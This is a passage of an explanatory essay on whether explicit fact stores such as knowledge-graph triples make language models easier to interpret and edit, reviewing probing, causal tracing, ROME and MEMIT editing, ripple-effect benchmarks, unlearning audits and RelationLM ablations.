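# Do explicit stores of facts make language models easier to interpret and edit?

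## Two places where a language model can keep a fact

A language model is a program that estimates what text comes next. Large ones, like those behind ChatGPT, can produce many facts, such as dates, capitals and the birthplaces of presidents. Most models store these facts across billions of numbers, which also encode grammar, style and everything else the model can do. For about ten years, some researchers have built models that also use a separate collection of facts, written as plain statements, which the model looks up as it runs. They argue that people can read this collection to see which facts the model has available, and correct a fact by changing its entry. How far this is true depends on how the model processes a fact from the collection before producing its output.

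### A birthplace in the weights

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "Obama was born in" it might give "Hawaii" a probability of 0.6, "Honolulu" 0.2 and "Kenya" 0.01 (the numbers are invented). The surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is a product of such steps, which Liu, Yogatama and Blunsom (2022), in *Relational Memory Augmented Language Models*, write as

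$$p(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_0, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

with $x_0$ a marker for the start of the text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine these probabilities, so that the tokens that really came next in the training text score higher. The usual measure of success is perplexity: take $-\log p$ for each token of a text the model has not seen, average, and take the exponential. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose among twenty equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

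Each training sentence that mentions Obama and Hawaii slightly changes a great many weights, which the model also uses for sentences about other people, so this procedure creates no separate entry for Obama's birthplace. The facts that a model can produce from its trained weights alone are its parametric knowledge. *The AI Hippocampus*, a survey of memory in language models by Jia, Li and colleagues (2026), calls it implicit memory. A card for lay readers in *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026) is headed "ChatGPT is not a database" and explains that the answer "just comes from probabilities". To learn whether a model has Obama's birthplace, one ordinarily has to prompt it and read the answer, which may change with the wording of the prompt.

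Weights also store facts incompletely. In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) summarize earlier findings that recall improves with the size of the model and with how often a fact appeared in training, which leaves rare facts poorly covered. Jia and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lu and others, which suggests that general pre-training could hardly get a collection of public facts the size of Wikidata into the weights. Pre-training is the long first phase in which a model learns from bulk text, and Wikidata is the open database that accompanies Wikipedia.

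### The same birthplace as a triple

A language model can keep the fact outside its weights as the triple (Obama, born in, Hawaii), which consists of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity. Many triples together form a knowledge graph, in which the entities are points and each relation is a labelled arrow from head to tail.

*Deep Neural Networks for Relation Extraction* (2021), a thesis on extracting triples from text, uses Obama as an example and reproduces a search engine's fact panel about him. The panel gives his birthplace as the Kapi'olani Medical Center in Honolulu, Hawaii, but the triple records only the state. The thesis also lists the Obamas' marriage twice, once from each spouse, because a link from Barack to Michelle does not create one in the other direction. Both details matter for editing. If a graph stores the hospital and the state in separate entries, changing the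 state leaves the hospital unchanged.

An explicit store is a collection of readable facts outside the model's weights that the model uses when it runs. The facts can be stored as triples or in other forms, such as text. Retrieval-augmented generation, the most common design today, puts whole passages from documents into the model's input. Triples are the clearest case to study because each entry is one fact. A store may hold millions of entries, so every design needs retrieval, a step that selects entries for the current text. In some designs, the model itself writes a query, called a lookup, to the store in the middle of a sentence.

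A language model with an explicit store still holds facts in its weights. If the store contains (Obama, born in, Hawaii), the same fact probably appeared many times in the model's training data. If someone changes the entry to Kenya, the store no longer matches the weights, which is a knowledge conflict. If someone deletes the entry, whatever the model can still answer about Obama's birthplace is residual knowledge.

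### What the proponents promise

Verga, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Facts as Experts*, complain that knowledge in a model's parameters is "inaccessible to inspection and interpretation". They argue that a model that answers a factual question correctly may have worked the answer out, exploited a statistical quirk of the test, or memorised the answer from training text that overlaps with the test, and that we can't tell which from the answer alone. As a remedy, they propose a store of symbolic facts, and report that users can add facts to it and overwrite existing ones without retraining.

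Liu and colleagues similarly argue that because ordinary models hold facts implicitly, it is "difficult to interpret what the language models know", and that the models' output often contradicts itself or the facts. They designed RelationLM, a model with a store of triples, to reduce both problems, and they write that explicit statements of fact "allow causal interventions and increase interpretability of language models".

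Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a now well-known example, in which a model names Hillary Clinton as Barack Obama's wife because the two names so often occur together. They credit the observation to Logan and colleagues (2019), in *Barack's Wife Hillary*, but in that paper Hillary appears only in the title, and the experiments report no model output that names her. Logan and colleagues did report that a language model of the time, trained on a text containing the sentence that *Super Mario Land* was a launch title for the Game Boy, still gave "PlayStation" a higher probability than "Game Boy" at that point in the sentence. They also had models complete sentences such as "X was born in" and checked the first token by hand. The small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, got 14% of birthplaces and 2% of spouses right. For birthplaces, it often offered "New", as in New York, even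 for famous people.

There is decent evidence that common words crowded out specific facts in the language models of 2019, and the Hillary case is best taken as an illustration of this. Today's models are much larger and have no trouble with facts about the Obamas.

The same experiment gave early evidence that a model can fail to use a fact that people can read in its store. Logan and colleagues tested their own model, KGLM, which copies facts from Wikidata. It got 85% of birthplaces right when it had to work out which person the sentence was about, and 94% when it was given that information. On spouses it did no better than GPT-2. It named the state a city is in correctly 9% of the time at best, against 62% for GPT-2. Logan and colleagues attribute the failure on cities to the model's choice of relation, not to the graph.

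### Designs from 2016 to 2026

The idea is older than large chatbots. In *A Neural Knowledge Language Model*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2016) described a model that copied words from triples about film actors, and they said users could change its facts without retraining it. KGLM followed in 2019, *Facts as Experts* and kNN-LM in 2020, RelationLM and RETRO in 2022, and KBLaM in 2024. kNN-LM stores stretches of text instead of facts, and RETRO also retrieves text. KBLaM connects a knowledge base to a language model through vectors, which are lists of numbers.

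Newer work changes pre-training itself. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, introduced LMLM (now usually short for "Limited Memory Language Model"), which learns from the start to look facts up instead of memorising them. Three more designs appeared in 2026. *KARLA* (2026) is for users who already own a knowledge base and want answers from it. Co-LMLM, by Feldman and colleagues, extends LMLM beyond triples. Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026), in *Search From the Start*, present QueryLM, which learns to search the web during pre-training and has no store of entities.

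### Three claims inside the word "interpretable"

Across this decade the word "interpretable" has covered at least three different claims, and they need different evidence.

The modest claim for an explicit store is that people can read its entries. Supporting it requires inspecting the store and checking that the model actually receives the readable text. Not every design passes this test. Feldman and colleagues say the memory in kNN-LM, RETRO and related designs is "not directly inspectable or editable". Co-LMLM passes in part, because its store returns facts as plain text but the query is a vector, which people can't read. Even a fully readable store doesn't list every fact the model can produce, because the weights also contribute facts.

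The claim that one can tell which entry produced a given output is much more ambitious. It concerns faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation identifies what actually produced the output. A log of retrieved entries is not enough to establish this. Suppose that a model writes "Hawaii" and the log includes (Obama, born in, Hawaii) among the entries it received. The model may have copied the entry, or it may have ignored it and produced "Hawaii" from its weights. The three explanations that Verga and colleagues list for a correct answer all remain possible. Testing the claim requires running the same prompt with and without the entry, leaving the other entries unchanged, for enough facts to see how often the answer depends on the entry that supposedly produced it.

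Another claim, control, is that changing an entry changes both what the model writes and what it infers. An edit can easily change the first without the second. A model might copy "Kenya" into the sentence "Obama was born in" but still answer "North America" when asked which continent he was born on. In 2016, Ahn and colleagues pointed out that a model might have Obama's year of birth and still be unable to complete "Barack Obama's age is", though this takes only a subtraction. They left such reasoning outside their study. A convincing test would edit many facts, then check each edited statement in several wordings, the conclusions that follow from it, and unrelated facts that should stay the same.

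Much of the published evidence addresses none of these claims. For example, KGLM reached a perplexity of 44.1 on its test text, while a comparable model without a graph reached 74.8. This improvement shows that the store helps the model predict text, but not that it helps people trace or correct an answer.

### Interventions, correlations and examples

An intervention changes one part of a system and holds the rest fixed, to see what the change causes. For Obama's birthplace, one would replace the tail entity of a single triple, leave the weights, the prompt and all other entries unchanged, and compare the outputs before and after. Any difference must come from the replacement, because nothing else changed.

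A correlation is weaker evidence. RelationLM has a gate value, a learned number between 0 and 1 that sets the mix of text context and stored facts in each prediction, with high values favouring the context. Liu and colleagues found that it averages 0.87 on words that belong to names and 0.92 on other words, so the store gets slightly more weight on names. But they didn't alter anything to obtain these averages, which therefore cannot show that any particular name came from the store. An illustrative example is also weaker evidence, because it shows that something can happen but not how often. Liu and colleagues print a few passages beside the triples retrieved for them, and label them "cherry-picked".

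Some tests change a single stored fact and show how the model's output changes. Ahn and colleagues changed an actress's stored birthplace from Oklahoma to Chicago, and the new city replaced the old one in the model's text while the other words stayed the same. Logan and colleagues changed Obama's stored birth date from 4 August 1961 to 21 March 2013, and KGLM's three most likely tokens became "March", "21" and "2013". Liu and colleagues changed Obama's birthplace in RelationLM's store, with similar success. These edits had clear results, but each test covered only one fact, and a method that worked for only half of all facts would still succeed in about half of such tests.

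In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) test thousands of facts in a single LMLM. For each fact, they give it the same prompts under three conditions: with the database intact, with the fact deleted, and with the fact deleted and retrieval switched off. If the model still answers correctly with retrieval off, the answer must come from the weights. If it answers correctly after the deletion only when retrieval is on, the answer must depend at least partly on what remains in the database.

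### Changing what a model reads

Even a clean intervention on the store can be interpreted in more than one way. RelationLM turns each retrieved triple into a short string of words and encodes it for use alongside the passage. Editing a triple therefore changes the model's input, much as typing "Obama was born in Kenya" into a chatbot does. Liu and colleagues grant that prompts can also serve as interventions on ordinary models, but they object that choosing a suitable prompt for each application remains difficult.

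When Ponkshe and colleagues gave QueryLM evidence that contradicted established facts, it followed that evidence more often than a comparison model that had received the same later training in search but had not practised it in pre-training. This result shows how the model treats its input. The false evidence did not change its weights, so the old answer can return once the evidence is removed. Changing parametric knowledge requires changing the weights, either by further training or by editing them directly.

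Unlike a prompt, an edit to a store persists, and it can reach every user whose text causes retrieval to select the entry. But the edit works only when retrieval selects the entry and the model follows it rather than its weights. That may be enough for a company correcting a birthplace in a product. A company legally required to erase someone's home address must also check what the model writes with the store switched off.

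## Reading and editing facts held in the weights

Without an explicit store, someone who wants to correct a birthplace has to find out what the weights hold and then change the weights. Researchers have worked on both tasks since about 2019, and an explicit store is worth building only if it works better than their methods. Those methods can already trace and rewrite single facts, though the early papers overstated how well the rewriting works.

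### Asking with a blank

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced LAMA, a test that turns a triple into a sentence with a gap. They wrote a template for each relation, such as "[S] was born in [O]", then filled in the subject and left the object blank. The model ranks about 21,000 words for the gap, and the test counts the fact as known if the right word comes first.

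The best model in the comparison was the large version of BERT, a Google model that fills gaps in text instead of continuing it. BERT put the right word first for 32.3% of about 34,000 Wikidata facts, while always giving the most common answer for each relation would score 22%. It scored 74.5% on relations with one answer per subject and one subject per answer, such as "capital of", but only 24.3% on relations with many of both.

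A model may give a wrong answer only because the prompt was badly worded. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, searched automatically for better prompts and raised accuracy on the LAMA benchmark from 31.1% to 39.6%. They concluded that testing with any one prompt gives a lower bound on how many facts a model holds.

A right answer can also mislead, because the model may only be guessing a common one. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, built a second test of the same relations in which every answer occurs equally often, and BERT's score fell from 30.4% to 16.5%. They also hid the subject, so that the prompt amounted to "[blank] was born in [blank]", and for more than half of the relations BERT's guesses still followed much the same distribution. BERT was mostly guessing common birthplaces, with some influence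 from the name. When the test asked where people had worked, the prompt "X used to work in Y" got 11% right, while "X was born in Y" got 40%, because the places BERT tends to put after "born in" happen to match the common answers in the test. The "born in" prompt came from the collection that Jiang and colleagues had mined, so some of their improvement was probably luck of this kind.

Petroni and colleagues themselves warned that BERT need not be right "for the right reasons". Current models are much larger and answer far more of these questions, but an answer alone still doesn't show how the model reached it, which is the difficulty Verga and colleagues raised. To find out, one has to intervene inside the model.

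### Tracing a fact through the layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass a vector for each token, called the hidden state, through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to this vector the output of an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a small network called an MLP, which works on one token at a time. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated which hidden states carry a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" three times.

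In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle" and the software records every hidden state. In the corrupted run, the software adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the model loses the answer. (In a similar example that Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, print, the probability of "Seattle" drops from 0.923 to 0.001.) The third run keeps the noise but resets one hidden state to its clean value. The indirect effect of that state is the probability it brings back:

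$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{noise, one state restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noise}}(\text{Seattle}).$$

Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Around that position, MLPs had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers take in an encoding of the subject and output information the model has stored about it, which attention in later layers then copies to the end of the sentence.

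### ROME: rewriting one fact

To test the proposal, they edited facts at the location that tracing had identified. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats one matrix $W$ in one MLP as a memory that maps keys to values. The key is a vector representing the subject, and the value is a vector representing what the model recalls about it. For example, in an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris, the key represents the Space Needle and the new value represents its location in Paris.

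ROME first computes the key $k_*$. It runs the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and averages the vectors that reach $W$ at the last token of the name. Then it searches for a value $v_*$ that would make the model continue with "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a". Finally it replaces $W$ with

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

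Here $C$ is a summary of the keys that normally reach this matrix, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, which is the new association. For any other key $k$, the output shifts by $\Lambda$ times the number $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k$. The formula keeps that number small for typical keys, but it is rarely zero, so the edit may also change the output for a subject whose key resembles that of the Space Needle. An edit to one entry in a store has no such side effect when it is made, because the text of the other entries stays the same.

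Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements from CounterFact, a dataset they built for the test. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in practically every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects whose facts should not have changed, the true answer still had the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. This is much stronger evidence than the single-fact edits used as illustrations in the KGLM and RelationLM papers.

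ROME's designers acknowledge its limits. The method changes one fact at a time and in one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. An edited model also invents false details that fit the edit. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and had invented the first vaccine.

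### Where tracing points and where edits work

On average, ROME's edits worked best in the middle layers that tracing had picked out, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they understood where the model stores facts. Hase and colleagues tested this link on 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. For each fact, they measured both the tracing effect and the success of a ROME edit at each of several layers.

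Edits generally did not work better where the tracing effect was larger, though they should if tracing finds where a fact is stored. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

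Part of the explanation is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. But they got similar results with other editing methods, other measures of success and a second dataset. They also tried tasks where location ought to matter more, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In all these tests, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to what the choice of layer already explained.

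An edit that succeeds at layer 6 doesn't show that the fact was stored there, because the edit may override what other layers contribute. Hase and colleagues rightly don't conclude that tracing is worthless. Tracing intervenes on the model as it runs and shows which states carry information about the answer, but where best to write a new answer is a separate question. Anyone who offers a successful edit as proof of a fact's location needs to show at least that the same edit fails elsewhere.

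### Thousands of edits

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended ROME to many facts at once. Their method, MEMIT, collects the new keys as the columns of a matrix $K_1$. A second matrix $R$ holds the difference between each desired value and what the layer now produces. The weight change is

$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1 K_1^{\top})^{-1},$$

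where $C_0$ stands for the keys of existing facts and holds the change back wherever it would disturb them. ROME forces the new association to hold exactly, while MEMIT accepts a small error on each new fact in exchange for less damage to the old ones. It also spreads the change over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J.

After MEMIT made 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in 98.9% of cases, and in 88.6% when the prompts were reworded. The edits did some damage to facts about similar subjects, for which the model favored the correct answer in 73.7% of cases, down from 83.5% before editing. When ROME edited the same facts one after another, the model favored the new answer in 50.2% of cases, and ROME's performance had begun to degrade at 32 edits.

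Much of this success came from lenient tests. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, took ordinary quiz questions that a model had got wrong, edited the right answers into the model, and asked the questions again as a user would. Earlier tests often used teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct answer while scoring it. For one of the quiz questions, "To whom was Grete Stern married?", the answer is "Horacio Coppola". Under teacher forcing, the model is given "Horacio" before it has to produce "Coppola", even if it would have written something else. Those tests also cut the output off at the length of the right answer, which hides any nonsense that follows.

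Without this help, six editing methods averaged 38.5% on Llama-2-7b-chat, an open chat model from Meta, compared with about 96% in earlier papers. That average understates the performance of weight editing a little, because two of the six methods, GRACE and WISE, leave the original weights unchanged and add extra memory modules. They scored 1.2% and 21.6%, mainly because the models gave the right answer and then continued with wrong ones. The other four average about 52%. On the newer Llama-3-8b, ROME reached 69.1% and MEMIT 64.9%, and both fell to about 57% when the question was worded differently from the edit.

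These figures are for one edit at a time. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row, average success fell to about 10%. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) had already described this pattern in GPT-J, which first loses earlier edits little by little and later breaks down.

Sequences of edits are still difficult in 2026. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared sequences with batches on Llama-3-8B. MEMIT and the newer AlphaEdit, which takes earlier edits into account, both failed after 2,000 edits in a row. The model lost the edited facts and also got much worse at an unrelated task, judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. A single batch of 10,000 edits still worked. They attribute the failure to the weights drifting further and further from their original values. They derive an update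 rule that keeps a running sum over all keys so far and, after each edit, produces the same weights as a single batch would have. The weights match exactly in theory, but they warn that rounding errors can build up in practice.

Other recent results are mixed. *HiEdit* (2026) chooses different layers for different facts. In selected examples, its edited model still answers correctly after 20,000 edits, while models edited with AlphaEdit and other methods have lost earlier facts or produce garbage. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) reports that RoSE, a method for making several edits to the same subject, fell from an overall score of 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40 on Llama-3.1-8B.

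The safest procedure for now is to keep a list of all edits and apply them to the original weights as one batch. Maintaining this readable list of facts outside the model is most of the work of keeping a store, although the model doesn't look up facts in the list when it runs.

### What else an edit should change

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark that measures whether an edit also changes the facts that follow from it and leaves other facts alone. It has 2,000 edits that add recent facts and 2,000 that insert false ones, 1,000 of them about popular subjects. Each edit comes with about 20 to 25 test questions of six kinds. In the paper's running example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

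| Kind of test | What to ask after the edit | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | Prince becomes an answer |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Carminowe's profession becomes an answer |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe becomes an answer, since Prince founded it |
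| Subject aliasing | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe becomes an answer |
| Preservation | Who else is Prince's sibling? | Tyka Nelson remains an answer |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | No change |

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked, and only questions whose underlying facts the model had got right before the edit. Even so, ROME, MEMIT and MEND, a method that trains a second network to produce the weight change, averaged between 38% and 66% correct. They scored 86.8% or better when a question used another name for the same subject. They did much worse on logical consequences, especially for well-known subjects. ROME on GPT-J got 53.8% of these right for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Of 200 wrong answers from a LLaMA model edited with ROME, only about a fifth repeated the old fact. In the rest, the model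 declined to answer or gave a new wrong answer.

Cohen and colleagues got the best results from a much simpler method, which left the weights alone and put the new fact in the prompt, beginning with "Imagine that". This beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA and by more than 10 on the larger GPT-NeoX. The result favours explicit stores, since many of them also work by adding a fact to the model's input. However, the comparison is generous to stores, because the prompt always contained the right fact, and a store has to retrieve it first. Multi-step questions also test edits kept in an external memory. A store doesn't work out the consequences of a fact by itself, as the two entries for the Obamas' marriage showed.

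RippleEdits is still in use, but its average scores alone are not enough to rank methods. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) ran 100 RippleEdits edits on several models and found that between 18 and 99 succeeded, depending on the model and method. A method that succeeds on only the 18 easiest edits may get a better average than one that succeeds on 99.

### Whether removed knowledge comes back

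Erasing a fact is harder than replacing it. Retraining the model without the data that contains the fact is certain to work, but it costs too much for large models. Most practical unlearning methods instead adjust the trained model's weights, for example by training it to make the unwanted text less likely. Developers then usually check whether the model still produces that text.

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, looked at the hidden states instead. They used two standard tests, one with invented author profiles and one with news articles and Harry Potter material. After unlearning, they trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to tell from the hidden states whether a text belonged to the material the model was supposed to forget. The probe succeeded for all the major unlearning methods they tried, including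 cases where the model passed the usual output checks.

They then measured how much the unlearning had removed. Let $Y$ be whether a text belongs to the forgotten material, and $B$ the hidden states of the original model. The information that $B$ gives about $Y$ splits into two parts,

$$I(Y;B) = I^{B}_{\text{uniq}} + I_{\cap},$$

where $I^{B}_{\text{uniq}}$ is what only the original model reveals, and so what the unlearning took away, and $I_{\cap}$ is what both models still reveal. The larger the shared part, the more vulnerable the model was to known attacks that try to reconstruct the forgotten data.

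The probe detects only whether a text was on the list, not the author's birthplace or anything else in the text. It can also succeed because the two groups of texts differ in topic or style, so its results are best compared with those from a model that never saw the material. The link to reconstruction attacks is more worrying. Together, these findings are good reason to doubt that a fact is gone from a model that has stopped stating it.

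Overwriting protects even less against someone who has kept a record of the edit. ROME adds a single matrix to $W$, so subtracting that matrix restores the old weights and the old answer.

### How much the weights can show

Weights are not completely opaque, though the case for explicit stores often starts from the claim that they are. Causal tracing can show which internal states restore the answer for a particular fact. *Memory in Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), treats the idea that MLPs act as key–value memories as a common working hypothesis, but notes exceptions to the division of labour between MLPs and attention. Edits can also leave detectable traces. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the simple form of ROME's weight change to identify the edited layer, and the altered matrix to identify the edited relation.

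These methods don't produce a readable list of the facts a model holds. Tracing starts from a prompt and an answer the investigator already has, so investigators can use it to examine Obama's birthplace but not to find facts nobody thought to ask about. For keeping a model up to date, Zhang and colleagues recommend using external memory first and making only small edits to the weights.

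## What the store contains and which facts are selected from it

Unlike tracing and editing the weights, a store of triples gives people a list of facts to search. RelationLM is a good example to examine closely because Liu and colleagues describe how triples get into its store and how a program picks some of them for each passage. They also measured how much worse the model predicts when parts of the triples are missing.

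### From training text to triples

Liu and colleagues built their store by running open information extraction over the model's training text. An open information extraction program turns a sentence into triples, using the sentence's own words instead of a fixed list of relations. *BenchIE* (Gashteovski, Yu and colleagues, 2021), a test of such programs, gives the example "Sen. Mitchell, who is from Maine, is a lawyer", which should produce (Sen. Mitchell, is from, Maine) and (Sen. Mitchell, is, a lawyer).

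RelationLM's main training text was WikiText-103, a collection of about 28,600 Wikipedia articles with 103 million words. Extraction produced 8.9 million triples covering 980,000 entities, or roughly nine per entity. An "entity" is a name as it appears in the text, so "Joe Biden" and "Biden" are separate entities.

### How tf-idf picks five names

RelationLM processes an article in segments of 512 tokens. After each segment, a tagger marks the names in it, and the program scores them by tf-idf, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". The score is high for a name that is frequent in this segment but rare in the collection as a whole. In its common form it is

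$$\text{tf-idf}(e) = n_e \times \log\frac{N}{N_e},$$

where $n_e$ is the number of times the name $e$ occurs in the segment, $N$ is the number of articles, and $N_e$ is the number of articles that mention $e$. Here is an example with 28,595 articles and invented counts:

| Name | Mentions in the segment | Articles that mention it | $\log(N/N_e)$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 2 | 60 | 6.17 | 12.3 |
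| Delaware | 1 | 400 | 4.27 | 4.3 |
| United States | 3 | 14,000 | 0.71 | 2.1 |

"United States" occurs most often but scores lowest, because about half of all articles mention it.

The program takes the five names with the highest scores and fetches every triple that has one of them as its head or tail. It puts these triples into a memory with 300 places, which the model uses while it predicts the next segment. When the memory is full, new triples replace the oldest ones, and the program empties the memory at the end of the article. Liu and colleagues found that increasing the memory beyond 300 places hardly improved the predictions.

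Five average names have about 45 triples between them, but a well-known name may have thousands. If the program retrieves more than 300 at once, it keeps a random selection, so a fact about the right person can be in the store but left out of the memory by chance. The program also retrieves facts about a person regardless of what the passage says about them, so a passage about Obama's childhood is as likely to retrieve his presidency as his birthplace.

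### What the retrieved facts tell a reader

Liu and colleagues print five of the triples retrieved into memory as the model worked through an article on Joe Biden's 2008 presidential campaign, just before a passage reporting that he became Barack Obama's running mate. Two came from earlier in the same article: (Joe Biden, senior Senator, Delaware) and one that gives the date in January 2007 when the campaign started. The triple (Joe Biden, was nominated, vice president), which Liu and colleagues call "highly predictive" of the passage, came from the article on Biden himself. Another, about his withdrawal in 1987, came from an article on his earlier campaign. The program also retrieved (Barack Obama, president of, United States) because the text had already mentioned Obama.

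This list shows that the model had a relevant fact from another article available, and a person could have checked that fact. But it doesn't show that the model used the fact, since the earlier part of the article and the weights may have made "running mate" likely anyway. Liu and colleagues report no test on this passage with the triple removed. They also cherry-picked their printed examples, so we can't use them to estimate how often the memory contains anything so relevant.

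The full list is even harder to interpret. It can contain 300 triples and stays the same for all 512 tokens of a segment. With so many triples about the people and places in a passage, a few will nearly always resemble the text that comes next, whether or not the model uses them. RelationLM weights the triples differently for each token and mixes them with the text through its gate, but the list doesn't show any of this.

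### Facts or a list of relevant names?

Ablations give better evidence of what the model gets from the store. These experiments remove or replace one part of a system and measure the effect. Liu and colleagues ran theirs on WikiText-103's development text, which is set aside for comparing designs.

| What the model received | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No store | 19.0 |
| Triples from Freebase | 19.0 |
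| Extracted triples, names chosen by tf-idf | 18.5 |
| Extracted triples, names chosen by frequency | 18.7 |
| Extracted triples, names chosen at random from the text | 19.1 |
| Extracted triples without the relation | 18.7 |
| Extracted triples without the relation and the tail | 19.0 |

The store improves perplexity by 0.5 points. Removing the relation from each fact, which reduces (Joe Biden, senior Senator, Delaware) to (Joe Biden, Delaware), still leaves a gain of 0.3 points. Removing the tail as well eliminates the gain because, as Liu and colleagues explain, the heads are names that the model has already read. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from providing the right names, even without the relations between them.

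The result for Freebase, a large public database that has since closed, fits this reading. It supplied slightly more triples per entity than extraction did, but it did not improve perplexity. Many of its triples came from the fact boxes on Wikipedia pages, which list facts such as occupation, birthplace and religion. Liu and colleagues think these are too general to help with most passages. Extracted triples have the advantage of reusing the wording of similar articles. Birthplaces are among the facts that people most want to check and correct, so a store can be useful for that purpose without improving perplexity.

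The improvement extends beyond names. Perplexity fell from 47.3 to 45.6 on words that belong to names and from 13.3 to 13.0 on all other words. Because names make up only 28% of the development text, these figures imply that the other words account for about 60% of the total improvement. One likely reason is that the tail of an extracted triple is often an ordinary phrase, such as "vice president".

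Research on RETRO, which retrieves passages instead of triples, also suggests that retrieval helps mainly through shared words. Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, trained a small version of RETRO and checked which tokens of the test text also appeared in the retrieved passages. Retrieval lowered the average prediction error by 11%. This gain came almost entirely from tokens that appeared in the retrieved passages, and predictions for the remaining tokens became slightly worse on balance. *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2023) reports that the benefit of retrieval correlates more closely with the number of shared words than with similarity of meaning.

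Word overlap between a retrieved passage and the text a model predicts doesn't rule out the use of facts, because a model that copies a birthplace from the passage is also reusing a shared word. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021), which introduced RETRO, describes cases in which a specific fact in the retrieved text made the corresponding words much easier to predict.

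A more direct test is to scramble the relations without changing the trained model. Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, did this with two models that answer multiple-choice questions using ConceptNet, a graph of everyday facts. On the OpenBookQA test, the models scored 66.8% and 68.0% with the intact graph, 67.0% and 67.3% with the relations randomly swapped, and 62.0% without a graph. With all but ten of the graph's connections deleted, they still scored 66.8% and 67.6%, so the stored facts can hardly explain the gain over having no graph. Whether the relations matter evidently depends on the task. On CommonsenseQA, whose questions come from ConceptNet itself, swapping the relations cut accuracy from about 57% to 53.4%, the same as without a graph.

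In some systems, even the choice of names makes little difference. In *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave random triples instead of matching ones to five models that receive triples during fine-tuning, a shorter round of training for one task. Scores mostly changed by less than one point. LUKE, for example, scored 92.34 on a reading test with matching triples and 92.39 with random ones. The passage in such a test usually contains the answer, so the model has little need for the triples. RelationLM, however, has to predict text it hasn't seen, and choosing randomly among the names in the passage eliminated the gain.

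RelationLM, then, uses the selected facts partly as a list of relevant words, but the ablations are too coarse to show how much. About 60% of the gain appears to remain without relations, but the published figures are rounded, so the true share could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. A model can also often infer a missing relation, since a politician listed next to a state probably represents it. Liu and colleagues probably trained each version separately, so the model trained without relations may have learned to rely on names more than the full model does.

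### Triples from text the model has not reached

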